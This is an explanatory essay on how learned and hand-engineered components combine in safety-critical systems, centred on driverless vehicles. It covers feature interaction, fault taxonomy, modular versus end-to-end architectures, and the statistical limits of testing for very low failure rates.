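# How reliably learned and hand-engineered components combine in safety-critical AI systems

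## What it means for components to combine reliably

Safety-critical systems, such as aircraft flight controls, nuclear shutdown systems and driverless cars, can injure people or do serious damage if they fail. Engineers build these systems from components, each with its own inputs, outputs and task. A hand-engineered component follows a program or a physical design that its makers can explain. A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behavior from training on data. Many current systems are composite, meaning that they contain both kinds of component. For example, Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, combined 18 learned models with conventional software.

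The people who build or approve such a system usually know more about its parts than about the whole. They can test a camera network on stored images and a brake on a bench long before there is a vehicle to put them in, but the results may not hold in the vehicle. Rushby (2011) writes in *Composing Safe Systems?* that engineers are good at predicting a system's properties from its components "most of the time", which is often enough. For example, a laptop owner can tolerate an occasional freeze, but not a fire. Such predictions have been less reliable for properties that must always hold, and investigators generally trace the failures to unexpected interactions. Rushby says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes and engines, and never their components.

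### Specifications and accuracy

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) shows how programmed and learned parts differ by comparing a tax program with an image captioner, each made of three parts. In the tax program, one part calculates the income that counts for tax, another calculates the deductions, some of which depend on that income, and the third writes the return. In the captioner, a neural network detects objects from a vocabulary of 1,000 and gives each a confidence score. A language model then turns the detected words into 500 plausible sentences without access to the photograph, and a ranking network compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

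The tax program has a specification that determines, for any allowed input, whether an output is correct. A single wrong return for a valid input is a bug, so a program that is right for 98% of taxpayers is unacceptable. Each part has a specification too, so an engineer can work on the deductions using the income part's specification, without reading its code. In principle, if the income is correct for the data, the deductions are correct for that income, and the return is correct given both, then the finished return is correct.

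Specifications also determine which component is at fault. If the deductions are wrong because the income figure was wrong, the deductions component processed its input correctly, and the engineer repairs the income component. The repair cannot make the program less correct, although it may expose another existing bug.

Nobody has written a specification for correct captions, so developers use machine learning to produce them and human judges, who may disagree, rate the results. Developers then measure the component's accuracy, which is the share of a set of examples on which it gives an acceptable answer. Accuracy is a poor basis for building a larger system because it is an average over one collection of inputs and does not identify the inputs on which the component fails. It may also have been measured on clean examples, whereas the language model in the finished system has to work with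 the detector's output, including its mistakes. And two components may fail on the same photographs or on different ones, so their separate accuracies do not determine the accuracy of the combined system.

People can also disagree about which component caused a failure. The captioner produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for one photograph, but the photograph contained no blender. Besmira Nushi and colleagues, who analyzed the system in 2017, could fault every component. The detector had listed a blender, though with a low score. The language model had accepted an odd sentence, and the ranker had chosen it despite the weak evidence for "blender". In another case, correcting the detector's output made the caption worse.

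A safety task is in one way easier to specify than captioning, which is an extreme case. Either a person is standing in front of the vehicle or not, and everyone agrees on what the vehicle should do about it. But a perception network takes an array of pixels as input, so a specification would have to define which arrays show a person. If engineers could write that down, they would have little need for the network. They can still write a partial specification. Kästner and colleagues mention invariants, conditions that every output must meet, and some of these can be stated formally even when correctness as a whole cannot.

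### Correct parts that interact badly

The same paper qualifies this contrast. Working programmers almost never see the formal specifications described in textbooks. Most specifications are prose documentation. Many cover only part of a component's behavior, leaving out side effects or memory use, and some exist only in the heads of the people who wrote the code. Ordinary software works despite these gaps because its makers can, in principle, state what was left unwritten when a dispute arises.

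Components may not combine reliably even when each is well specified. Telephone engineers learned this from feature interaction, in which one feature of a system changes the effect of another. For example, call forwarding sends a caller to a different number when the line is busy, while call waiting sounds a tone so that the person on the line can take the second call. If a subscriber has both, the features conflict when a second call arrives, and neither description specifies which should apply. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, considers a phone system that ranks such features and applies only the highest-ranked one. The lower-ranked feature then does nothing, although its own description requires it to act. A real system needs some rule for resolving these conflicts. According to Avaya's *Interactions for Precedence Call Waiting*, a subscriber with both forwarding and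 precedence call waiting hears the tone first, and the call is forwarded after a timeout. Work on either feature alone would not have produced this rule, because it concerns how the two combine.

Zave argues that many interactions are useful, and that whether one is good or bad often depends on what the user wanted.

The difficulty grows with the number of parts, because the possible combinations multiply, and it is greater when the parts act on the physical world. Kästner and colleagues describe a house with a heater, a ceiling fan and a motorized window, each with its own controller. Warm air from the heater may travel past the fan and out of the window. To specify how each controller affects the room's temperature, an engineer would need to know the layout of the house, the physics of the airflow and the behavior of the other two controllers. The paper quotes the software researcher Michael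 Jackson: "the physical world has no compositionality." Engineers still divide large systems into parts because nobody can keep all the details in mind, and this usually works.

Programming components by hand does not guarantee that they combine well, but when two of them conflict, an engineer can usually find the requirement missing from the specification, add it, and check the code against it. With a learned component, there may be no such requirement to add, in which case the engineer can only retrain the component and measure its average performance again.

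### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines failure, error and fault in terms that much of the field still uses. A failure is an event in which a system's delivered service departs from correct service. An error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

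If a shuttle bus's perception network saw few wheelchair users in training, that gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months. When a wheelchair user crosses the road and the network leaves them off its list of nearby objects, the incomplete list is an error. Once the network passes that list on, the perception component has failed, and its failure is a fault within the shuttle as a whole. The software that sets the speed then plans for an empty road, which is correct given the list it received. If the shuttle does not brake, the shuttle has failed. It may still brake if the next camera image adds the person to the list in time. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of a system, either because something redundant catches them or because nothing uses the wrong value.

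*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes component failures, which start with a part that does its job badly, from system failures, in which every component meets its requirements but the way they interact causes harm. A vehicle crash caused by broken brakes is a component failure, even if the whole vehicle is destroyed.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is the standard example of components that each work as expected but fail in combination. According to *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), the landing legs gave off spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The software engineers had understood such a signal to mean touchdown, so the software shut down the engines when it received one, as required, and the spacecraft fell to the surface. Making the legs or the software more reliable would not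 have prevented the loss, because both were already working as expected.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what counts as a failure. Leveson holds that the lander's software did not fail, since it met its requirements. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system follows a specification that describes its function inadequately. The simplest approach is to judge a component against its specification and the whole system against what people need from it. By these standards, the lander's components worked but the system failed, because the spacecraft was lost.

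On November 8, 2017, its first day carrying passengers in Las Vegas, a driverless Navya shuttle met a truck backing into an alley. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) reports that the shuttle detected the truck at 45 meters, began to slow at 30 and stopped about 3 meters away, as programmed. The truck kept coming and hit it 11 seconds later. Nobody was hurt. City officials said the "shuttle did what it was supposed to do" (Fortune, 2017), and it had followed its stopping rule. But the truck driver had assumed that it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. The attendant could have sounded the horn or moved the shuttle with a hand-held controller, which was in a storage space at one end of the cabin. KNPR's *Feds* (2019) reported that the investigators thought the truck driver was probably at fault and that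 the lack of quick access to the controller contributed. Since the driver made a mistake, this was not purely a system failure. Still, the operating company responded by requiring attendants to keep the controller at hand, and did not change the shuttle's sensors or brakes.

The system that has to work reliably can extend well beyond the vehicle. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's robotaxis treated dark signals as four-way stops, as designed, and got through more than 7,000 of them. The cars also occasionally request confirmation before proceeding. With so many signals out at once, these requests piled up, replies came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. The same procedure had worked in smaller outages. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a center for internet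 law, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that an operator that treats each vehicle as independent may find such a jam hard to clear. Testing cars one at a time would have been unlikely to reveal a shortage that appears only when hundreds of cars need the same help.

How much of the danger comes from interactions is debatable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, hold that most accidents involving software stem from mistaken requirements, and that the software does exactly what its programmers intended. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the importance of system failures but concentrate on components, because current learned components are unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure by themselves. A system with learned components is therefore exposed to both system failures and component failures.

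### Reliability, robustness and safety

Reliability is how often something works under the conditions in which it was measured. Robustness is how well it keeps working when conditions or inputs change. Safety, as Leveson defines it, is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. She gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front, even though the brakes work reliably.

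Any of the three can be present without the other two, as three imaginary versions of a shuttle show:

- **A fair-weather shuttle** brakes for 9,999 of every 10,000 pedestrians in dry daylight, where its makers tested it. In fog it misses most of them, and its operator runs it in fog. It is reliable, but neither robust nor safe.
- **An all-weather shuttle** misses one pedestrian in 50, and does so in sun, rain and fog alike. It is robust, but nobody would call it reliable or safe.
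- **A shuttle that halts at every doubt** stops for leaves and shadows, and in rain it does not move at all. It seldom finishes its route and any change of weather defeats it. On a quiet private road it also never hurts anyone.

The halting shuttle is safe only where standing still is harmless, and standing still in front of the Las Vegas truck was not. For this reason, Dulac and colleagues treat safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings. They point out that an inspector can establish that a valve is reliable by examining the valve, but has to look at the rest of the plant to tell whether the plant is safe.

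### A shuttle that must brake for pedestrians

The calculations below use the example of a hypothetical low-speed shuttle. It has a learned perception component that detects pedestrians, a programmed planner that decides when to brake, and conventional brakes. A demand is an occasion on which the shuttle must act correctly to prevent harm, which here means braking for a pedestrian. The failure probability per demand is the chance that a component, or the whole shuttle, fails on such an occasion.

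| Quantity | Assumed figure |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian demands | 10 an hour |
| Target for the whole shuttle | at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, or 10⁻⁸ per demand |
| Learned perception | misses 1 demand in 1,000 |
| Programmed planner | fails on 1 demand in 1 million |
| Brakes | fail on 1 demand in 10 million |

The component figures are assumptions, but the target is realistic. Bloomfield and Rushby start from American roads, which have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. A car about ten times safer would cause one death per billion miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths an hour, which they round up generously to around 10⁻⁷. They doubt that this would satisfy the public, and quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the present toll, would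 be a disaster. They find a target 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible, which would be at least as strict as the 10⁻⁹ an hour that applies to catastrophic failures in airliners. The shuttle's target is therefore fairly lenient, though it counts every dangerous failure to brake, even if the pedestrian jumps clear.

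## Choosing which parts to learn and where to divide the system

The example shuttle has a learned perception component and a programmed planner, but engineers could build it in other ways, and their choice affects what they can later test, prove and repair. To choose, they can first list the functions the vehicle needs. For each function, they ask whether anyone can write a specification for it and whether anything can check its output, then decide whether to program or train it. Finally, they decide what the components pass to each other.

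Engineers should program any function whose formula they already know, because a network trained on examples could only approximate it. For example, a vehicle's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take hold. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) makes the same point about arithmetic. When asked to multiply 3456 by 3678, ChatGPT writes a short program and reports the result.

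Nobody can write down what makes one path through traffic better than another on every street, but a short program can check whether a proposed path stays clear of every object on a list. Engineers can therefore train one component to propose paths and program another to reject the dangerous ones, provided the list is right.

The list comes from the perception component, which is the hardest to check. It has no full specification, and a program that could reliably find the pedestrians it missed would itself be the detector engineers need. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, allows a partial check because it can detect an object in the road even when it cannot identify it. Beyond that, engineers have to train the component, test it heavily and restrict the operating conditions, for example to a fixed route at low speed.

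### Two principles for dividing a system

Two older papers, neither of them about machine learning, explain much of how engineers decide where one component should end and the next begin. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) compares two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, Tempus completes only about 40 of every million watches he starts, because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004. Hora completes nine of every ten units he starts, and loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. He must complete 111 units per watch, but Simon calculates that Tempus still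 takes about 4,000 times as long.

The story explains why complex things tend to consist of stable parts. To explain where the boundaries lie, Simon introduces near-decomposability, which means that interactions are much stronger within parts than between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, almost regardless of the other rooms. The whole building takes days, and during that time one thermometer per room is enough to describe it. Simon's theory predicts that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and that over a long period it depends on them only through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature.

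For the shuttle, this favors a boundary between the planner and the brakes. The planner only has to send a target deceleration, and the details of the hydraulics hardly affect the planner. Engineers can test the brakes on a bench and expect most of the results to hold in the vehicle. However, near-decomposability is an approximation that neglects weak interactions. Engineers who can accept only one failure in 100 million demands cannot assume that a weak interaction is harmless. Simon also wonders whether the world looks decomposable partly because people fail to notice or understand the parts that aren't.

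David Parnas proposed a different principle in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which compares two ways to divide a small indexing program. One follows the order of processing, with separate components for input, rearranging lines, sorting and output. These components share a layout of data in memory, so a programmer who changes the layout has to change nearly all of them. In the other version, each component hides a decision that might later change, such as how to store the lines, and other components can reach the data only through its interface. Parnas called this information hiding. A change should stay inside one component as long as the interface stays the same.

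The two principles can conflict. Engineers retrain a perception network often, so information hiding favors separating it from the planner. But much of what the network extracts from an image could matter to the planner, and Simon's criterion favors keeping parts together when they interact this strongly. Much of the dispute over driverless cars is about this boundary.

Information hiding also works less well for learned components. A retrained detector may keep the same output format but make different mistakes, which a component trained on the old output may handle badly. In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) propose that a learned component's interface specify statistical requirements as well as a format, such as how closely its confidence scores must match its actual accuracy. A check at the boundary would test each output against the current rules and keep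 a record. After a change, engineers would recheck only the altered component and the interfaces next to it. They could then check the stated requirements, but this would not guarantee that the reasoning beyond the interface is complete. Schuler and colleagues describe the practical tools as an open challenge.

### What hand-written rules and interfaces miss

Tesla used to build perception and planning as separate components because they were easier to debug. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who heads the company's AI team, explains why it stopped. In one example, a car on a two-way road can avoid a large puddle only by entering the oncoming lane. A programmer would have to set penalties for driving through the puddle and for being on the wrong side of the road, and the right balance depends on the scene, including how far ahead the view is clear. In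 other examples, the car waits for the last of several chickens to cross, although there is no risk of a collision, but backs up and drives around some geese because they are standing still. Ordinary braking also requires a compromise that varies with speed, since braking early is smoother but slower. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy as calling such choices "mini-trolley problems", which the network learns to settle from human driving.

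These examples show that good driving is hard to program. They show less about safety, because most of them concern comfort, courtesy or progress. A rule against entering the oncoming lane when a vehicle is approaching is easy to write, although the car still has to detect the vehicle.

Adding rules to cover more cases can also create conflicts between rules that are sensible on their own, as happens with call forwarding and call waiting. Expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s, had this problem on a larger scale. Their builders interviewed specialists and encoded what they learned as if-then rules, sometimes thousands of them. Two reasonable rules could apply to the same case and lead to different actions, and a case nobody had foreseen might match no rule. As the list grew, the effect of a new rule became harder to predict.

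A general rule can help settle conflicts. Kästner and colleagues mention cars in which the cruise control, the emergency braking and the map may each give a different speed, and the car uses the lowest. Such a rule covers conflicts nobody anticipated, although the Las Vegas collision shows that a stopped vehicle is not always safe.

Interfaces chosen by people can also discard information that a later stage needs. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how a programmer might represent a nearby vehicle by its type, its speed and whether its turn signal is on. The planner then receives nothing else that the cameras recorded about the vehicle. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that driving involves "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer."

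Information about uncertainty can be lost in the same way. If the shuttle's perception component passes on only definite detections of pedestrians, the planner cannot slow the shuttle slightly for a possible one. The engineers could add a confidence score, but then the planner has to use it sensibly, and later stages may need it too. Elluswamy says carrying uncertainty through a whole system of separate components is very difficult.

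### From many models to one network

The older approach to self-driving uses many separate models. Baidu's Apollo, which had 18 models when researchers described it in 2020, is typical. Waymo started in a similar way, with separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and recognizing when a light turns green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the result "modular spaghetti" and says it becomes impossible to maintain at scale.

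Kästner and colleagues point out that learning algorithms can find patterns across millions of parameters, so they do not have the mental limits that force programmers to divide large systems. In the image-captioning competition, some teams divided the task among several models and others trained just one. Dividing a learned system is therefore optional, but it lets engineers build in what they know about the task or reuse a model trained on other data.

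Engineers train an end-to-end system as a whole, from sensor input to action. The idea goes back at least to ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau built in the late 1980s to steer a vehicle. Tesla's version takes in camera video, the planned route and the car's own motion, and produces steering and acceleration. Training uses errors in the final controls to adjust the whole network, including the layers that process the video, so the network can learn which details matter for driving without a person choosing them. Elluswamy adds that a single network takes a predictable time to respond, whereas branching software can take a varying amount of time.

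The main difficulty is the amount of input. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input can amount to two billion tokens (small units of data), from which the network has to produce about two, for steering and acceleration, so it could easily learn accidental correlations. Tesla addresses this with more data and careful selection. The company's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati, and automatic filters pick out the rare and informative cases.

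Elluswamy says that Tesla's end-to-end network can also produce readable outputs, such as detected objects, traffic lights and road edges, or an explanation of a decision in words, and that these help with debugging and give some assurance about safety. The assurance is limited because the car's driving does not have to depend on these outputs, so the car could mark a pedestrian correctly on its display and still fail to brake.

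Wayve, a startup that also trains one large model for the whole driving task, argues that such a model adapts more easily to new cities. But Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram and could find few details about it. It suspects that both Wayve and Tesla play down how modular their systems are, because investors like the idea of a single model.

### Mobileye's argument for separate components

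Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has made the most detailed case for dividing the task. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) starts from the amount of data that very high reliability requires. Suppose a system may fail on at most a fraction ε of its inputs. To distinguish a system that meets this target from one that fails twice as often, engineers need on the order of 1/ε examples, because with far fewer they would probably see no failures from either system. For the shuttle's target of 10⁻⁸ failures per demand, that is about 100 million demands.

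A division into components may avoid this if a dangerous failure requires several events to coincide. For example, a car may hit another vehicle if its detector misses the vehicle (z₁) while the vehicle is in a dangerous position (z₂). The probability of both is

P(z₂) × P(z₁ given z₂).

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector misses vehicles in dangerous positions no more often than vehicles in general, because the dangerous ones are close and easier to see. Engineers can then use the overall miss rate, which they can measure on every vehicle in view, including unusual ones parked at the roadside. More generally, suppose that a failure requires T events, and that the earlier events raise the probability of each later one by a factor of at most c. Then

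P(failure) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T).

If three events each have a probability of one in a million and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Engineers could obtain this bound without observing a complete failure.

The result depends heavily on c. If a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in a million, but the radar also misses one in ten of the vehicles that the camera misses, then c is 100,000. To rule this out by testing, engineers would need to observe enough of the rare camera misses to see how often the radar misses the same vehicle. The proof also leaves a remainder, the probability that the system fails although all its components work. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this is close to zero and give a sudden tire explosion as an example. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander would also belong in the remainder, so the theorem does not rule out system failures of that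 kind.

Research on language models also gives some support for training on intermediate steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers models that reach an answer by applying the same learned step repeatedly. If the training data include every intermediate step, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps, provided the step is learnable at all. If the data include only the final answers, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

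But learning the whole can also be easier. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a step with arbitrary outputs for D different inputs, so any learning method may do badly with fewer than D/2 examples. Applying the step a second time always gives 0, so learning only the final output requires no examples. Similarly, engineers who train a perception component to label everything in view may spend effort on distinctions that never affect the driving. Both results concern one repeated step, so they apply only loosely to a vehicle whose components do different jobs.

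In their 2024 article, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz concede that a list of objects and road features may be too poor to capture everything that matters, a limitation they call bias. An end-to-end network avoids this bias but has more variance, meaning that it may fit its training data and fail on new cases, and its developers have to compensate with more data. To show how slow this can be, they give the example of a fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, with 1,000 kinds of rare failure that each have a probability of one in a billion per hour. The fleet therefore meets about one failure a day. To make it ten times safer, the developers have to eliminate 900 of the 1,000 kinds, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate would take around three years, even if every repair works and causes no new failures. On the same assumptions it would actually take about 2,300 days, or a little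 over six years, because failures become less frequent as the developers remove them. The real number of rare failures is unknown, so the example does not predict how long any company will need.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, give another reason why rare situations are hard to learn. There are often several safe ways to drive through an ordinary scene, but a recording shows only one, which makes it a noisy example. What the network learns about a rare situation with probability p grows in proportion to pT, where T is the number of training examples, while the noise from ordinary scenes grows in proportion to √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The learning exceeds the noise only when T is at least about 1/(dp²), so a situation ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many examples. The analysis uses a very simple network,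 and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say it does not rule out end-to-end learning. But it does support training perception separately, because whether a pedestrian is in front of the vehicle has one right answer, while how to drive often has several.

Separate training also gives engineers some control over what a network learns. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn in *Driving The Long Tail* (2026) that a network trained only on driving actions may learn to stop when the surrounding cars stop, without learning the actual reason for stopping.

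Mobileye also disputes Tesla's point about values. Mobileye's *Driving AI* argues that pure end-to-end training raises an alignment problem, the difficulty of making a system's goals match what people want. For example, human drivers often roll through stop signs, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, citing Elon Musk, say Tesla had to remove such cases from its training data. They conclude that end-to-end training moves human decisions and errors from the program to the selection of data, where the errors may be harder to find.

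### Waymo's middle course

The dispute is partly about what "end-to-end" means. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo told an interviewer that the term describes how engineers train a system, which may still have separate modules. Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that some engineers therefore distinguish "monolithic" from "modular" end-to-end systems.

Waymo's current design is modular in this sense. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, which Waymo published in December 2025, describes a model with three main parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, lidar and radar and reacts quickly. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around even though the lane is clear. A world decoder uses the output of both to predict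 what other road users will do and to propose a path.

Waymo trains these parts jointly, so training adjusts all of them to reduce errors in the final output. The parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is set by training, and readable descriptions of objects and road layout. According to Understanding AI, the embeddings probably resemble those in an earlier Waymo paper, which could capture details such as the position of a pedestrian's head, arms and legs. The embeddings preserve information that a hand-written format would lose, and the readable descriptions let engineers check whether the encoder missed any objects.

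The check is incomplete because the decoder also uses the embeddings, so it could propose a bad path even when the list of objects is correct. Partly for this reason, a separate "validation layer" checks every proposed path before the car follows it. In an August 2026 post, Waymo said that this layer tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws, and called it "AI-based", so at least part of it is probably learned. Waymo also said in the post that fewer, larger models have worked better than many small ones, but argued against a single network because its decisions are hard to understand.

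Most of these statements come from Tesla (Elluswamy), Mobileye (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz) and Waymo, each describing its own products. Understanding AI and Axios are independent, but they rely mainly on interviews and company material. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports Waymo's finding that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standard at its scale, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favor Waymo. In 2024 Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz wrote that nobody had yet shown that collecting failures and retraining was enough to make a driverless car safe. Elluswamy has since said that Tesla runs robotaxis in Austin without a safety driver, but that alone does not show how safe they are.

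None of these accounts compares two designs that use the same sensors and data on the same roads. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla's rely on cameras, so even a large difference in their crash records would not show which architecture is better.

The sources agree more about what each design allows engineers to inspect. GM's *Compound AI*, another company's account of its own approach, says engineers can validate each stage of a modular system separately, and Elluswamy agrees that such systems are easier to debug. The table compares four designs.

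| Design | What engineers can test | What they can prove | How they can repair a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully programmed | Each component against its specification, and the whole vehicle | That the code meets its specification, but not that the rules cover every situation | Correct the faulty rule and check for conflicts with other rules |
| Modular learned, as in Apollo | Each network on labeled examples, each programmed component against its specification, and the whole vehicle | Properties of the programmed components, if the networks' outputs are correct | Retrain one network, then recheck the components that use its output |
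| Jointly trained with readable intermediates, as at Waymo | The readable objects and road layout, and the whole vehicle, but not the full meaning of the embeddings | That a programmed check rejects certain paths, if the objects it receives are correct | Add examples, retrain the connected networks and retest them all, or change the separate check |
| Pure end-to-end | The whole vehicle, on roads and in simulation, with any readable side outputs as clues | Very little about safe driving, because no specification connects pixels to correct actions | Add or remove training examples, retrain the network and retest everything |

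## What testing a learned component can show

Engineers have to test the learned parts in any of these designs. To estimate how often a learned component will fail in service, they draw demands at random from the conditions of use, so that each kind appears in the test about as often as it will in service. They then run the component on each demand, judge whether its output is correct, and count the failures.

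For the shuttle, testers might record the route at all hours and in all seasons, pick pedestrians at random from the recordings, and have people check whether the network detected each one in time to brake.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose the component fails on each demand with probability p, and one failure does not make another more likely. The chance that it handles n demands without failing is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

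(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. After n demands without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. The 95% means that a component worse than 3/n would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The chance that this particular component is good enough also depends on what the engineers knew about it beforehand.

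In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) express the rule as testing for about three times the average distance between crashes. In their example, New York's 13,437 medallion taxis had seven deadly or serious crashes in 2015, or one every 134 million miles. Showing that a driverless taxi does at least as well would take about 400 million miles of testing without such a crash, or five months of driving for the whole taxi fleet.

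To support a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the shuttle's perception component, engineers need about 3,000 demands without a failure, or 300 hours on the route. But a component that misses exactly one pedestrian in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of passing that test. To pass nine times out of ten, a component would need a failure probability about 28 times lower than 10⁻³. A component that is better than 10⁻³ is more likely to pass a test that allows one failure, but that test needs about 4,700 demands.

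Showing that the whole shuttle meets its target of 10⁻⁸ failures per demand requires 3 × 10⁸ demands without a failure. At 10 demands an hour, that is about 3,400 years of continuous driving.

### The limit in aircraft and cars

Researchers pointed out this problem in the early 1990s, after computers had begun to take over flight controls. The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system that only just meets it has about a 10% chance of causing such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft may have many such systems. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour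 flight. To see one failure, testers would wait an average of more than a million years if they ran one copy of the system, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. The bugs that cause failures most often show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

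*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Large commercial fleets can now drive hundreds of millions of miles, but only after the release that the testing was meant to justify. Testing is much more useful for common outcomes. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a few million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that driverless cars have a rate at least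 that low.

### How conventional engineering goes further

Airliners are certified and have a good safety record, although nobody has tested one for 10⁹ hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers also examine how a system was designed and built, which can make them confident that it has few faults or none. If a program has no faults, its design will never cause a failure, however long it runs.

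This prior confidence greatly increases what a test can show. Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t),

so the odds of another t₀ hours are only even. For a 95% chance, the observer can look ahead only one nineteenth of the time already tested.

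Engineers who have reason to think the system is free of faults can predict safe operation much further ahead. They use conservative Bayesian inference, stating only the prior confidence they can defend and assuming the worst about everything else. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) show in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that engineers with 93% prior confidence that the system has no faults can predict, with 95% confidence, that it will operate safely for ten times as long as they have tested it.

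Suppose 930 of 1,000 designs have no faults. In the worst case, the other 70 have faults that are rare enough to stay hidden in most tests but common enough to show up later. About 55 of the 70 then pass the test, so 985 designs pass. Over a later period ten times as long as the test, only about five of those 55 keep working. That leaves 935 working designs out of the 985 that passed, or 95%.

Most of the final confidence existed before the test, which raised the share of fault-free designs only from 93% to a little over 94%. With a prior confidence of 50%, engineers could make predictions for only a fifth as much operation as they had tested.

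Early operation can then support later operation. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that a new system needs assurance for 10⁹ hours over its lifetime, but that the few copies in service in the first year will run for only 10⁵ hours in total. With the tenfold multiplier, 10⁴ hours of testing would cover that year. If the first year passes without a failure, that experience supports a second year with more copies, and so on. This works only if the fleet doesn't grow too fast. With a multiplier of five, Bishop and colleagues calculate that a year of safe operation supports another five years for a fleet of constant size, but less than a year and a half if new vehicles keep joining at a steady rate.

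Engineers would find it harder to justify 93% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini mentioned simple designs, small changes to trusted products and a good track record as possible grounds. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten projects. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that many methods had such a record, since developers had published little evidence of how their products performed, and in 2011 they complained that this had hardly changed.

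### Why a learned component starts with less

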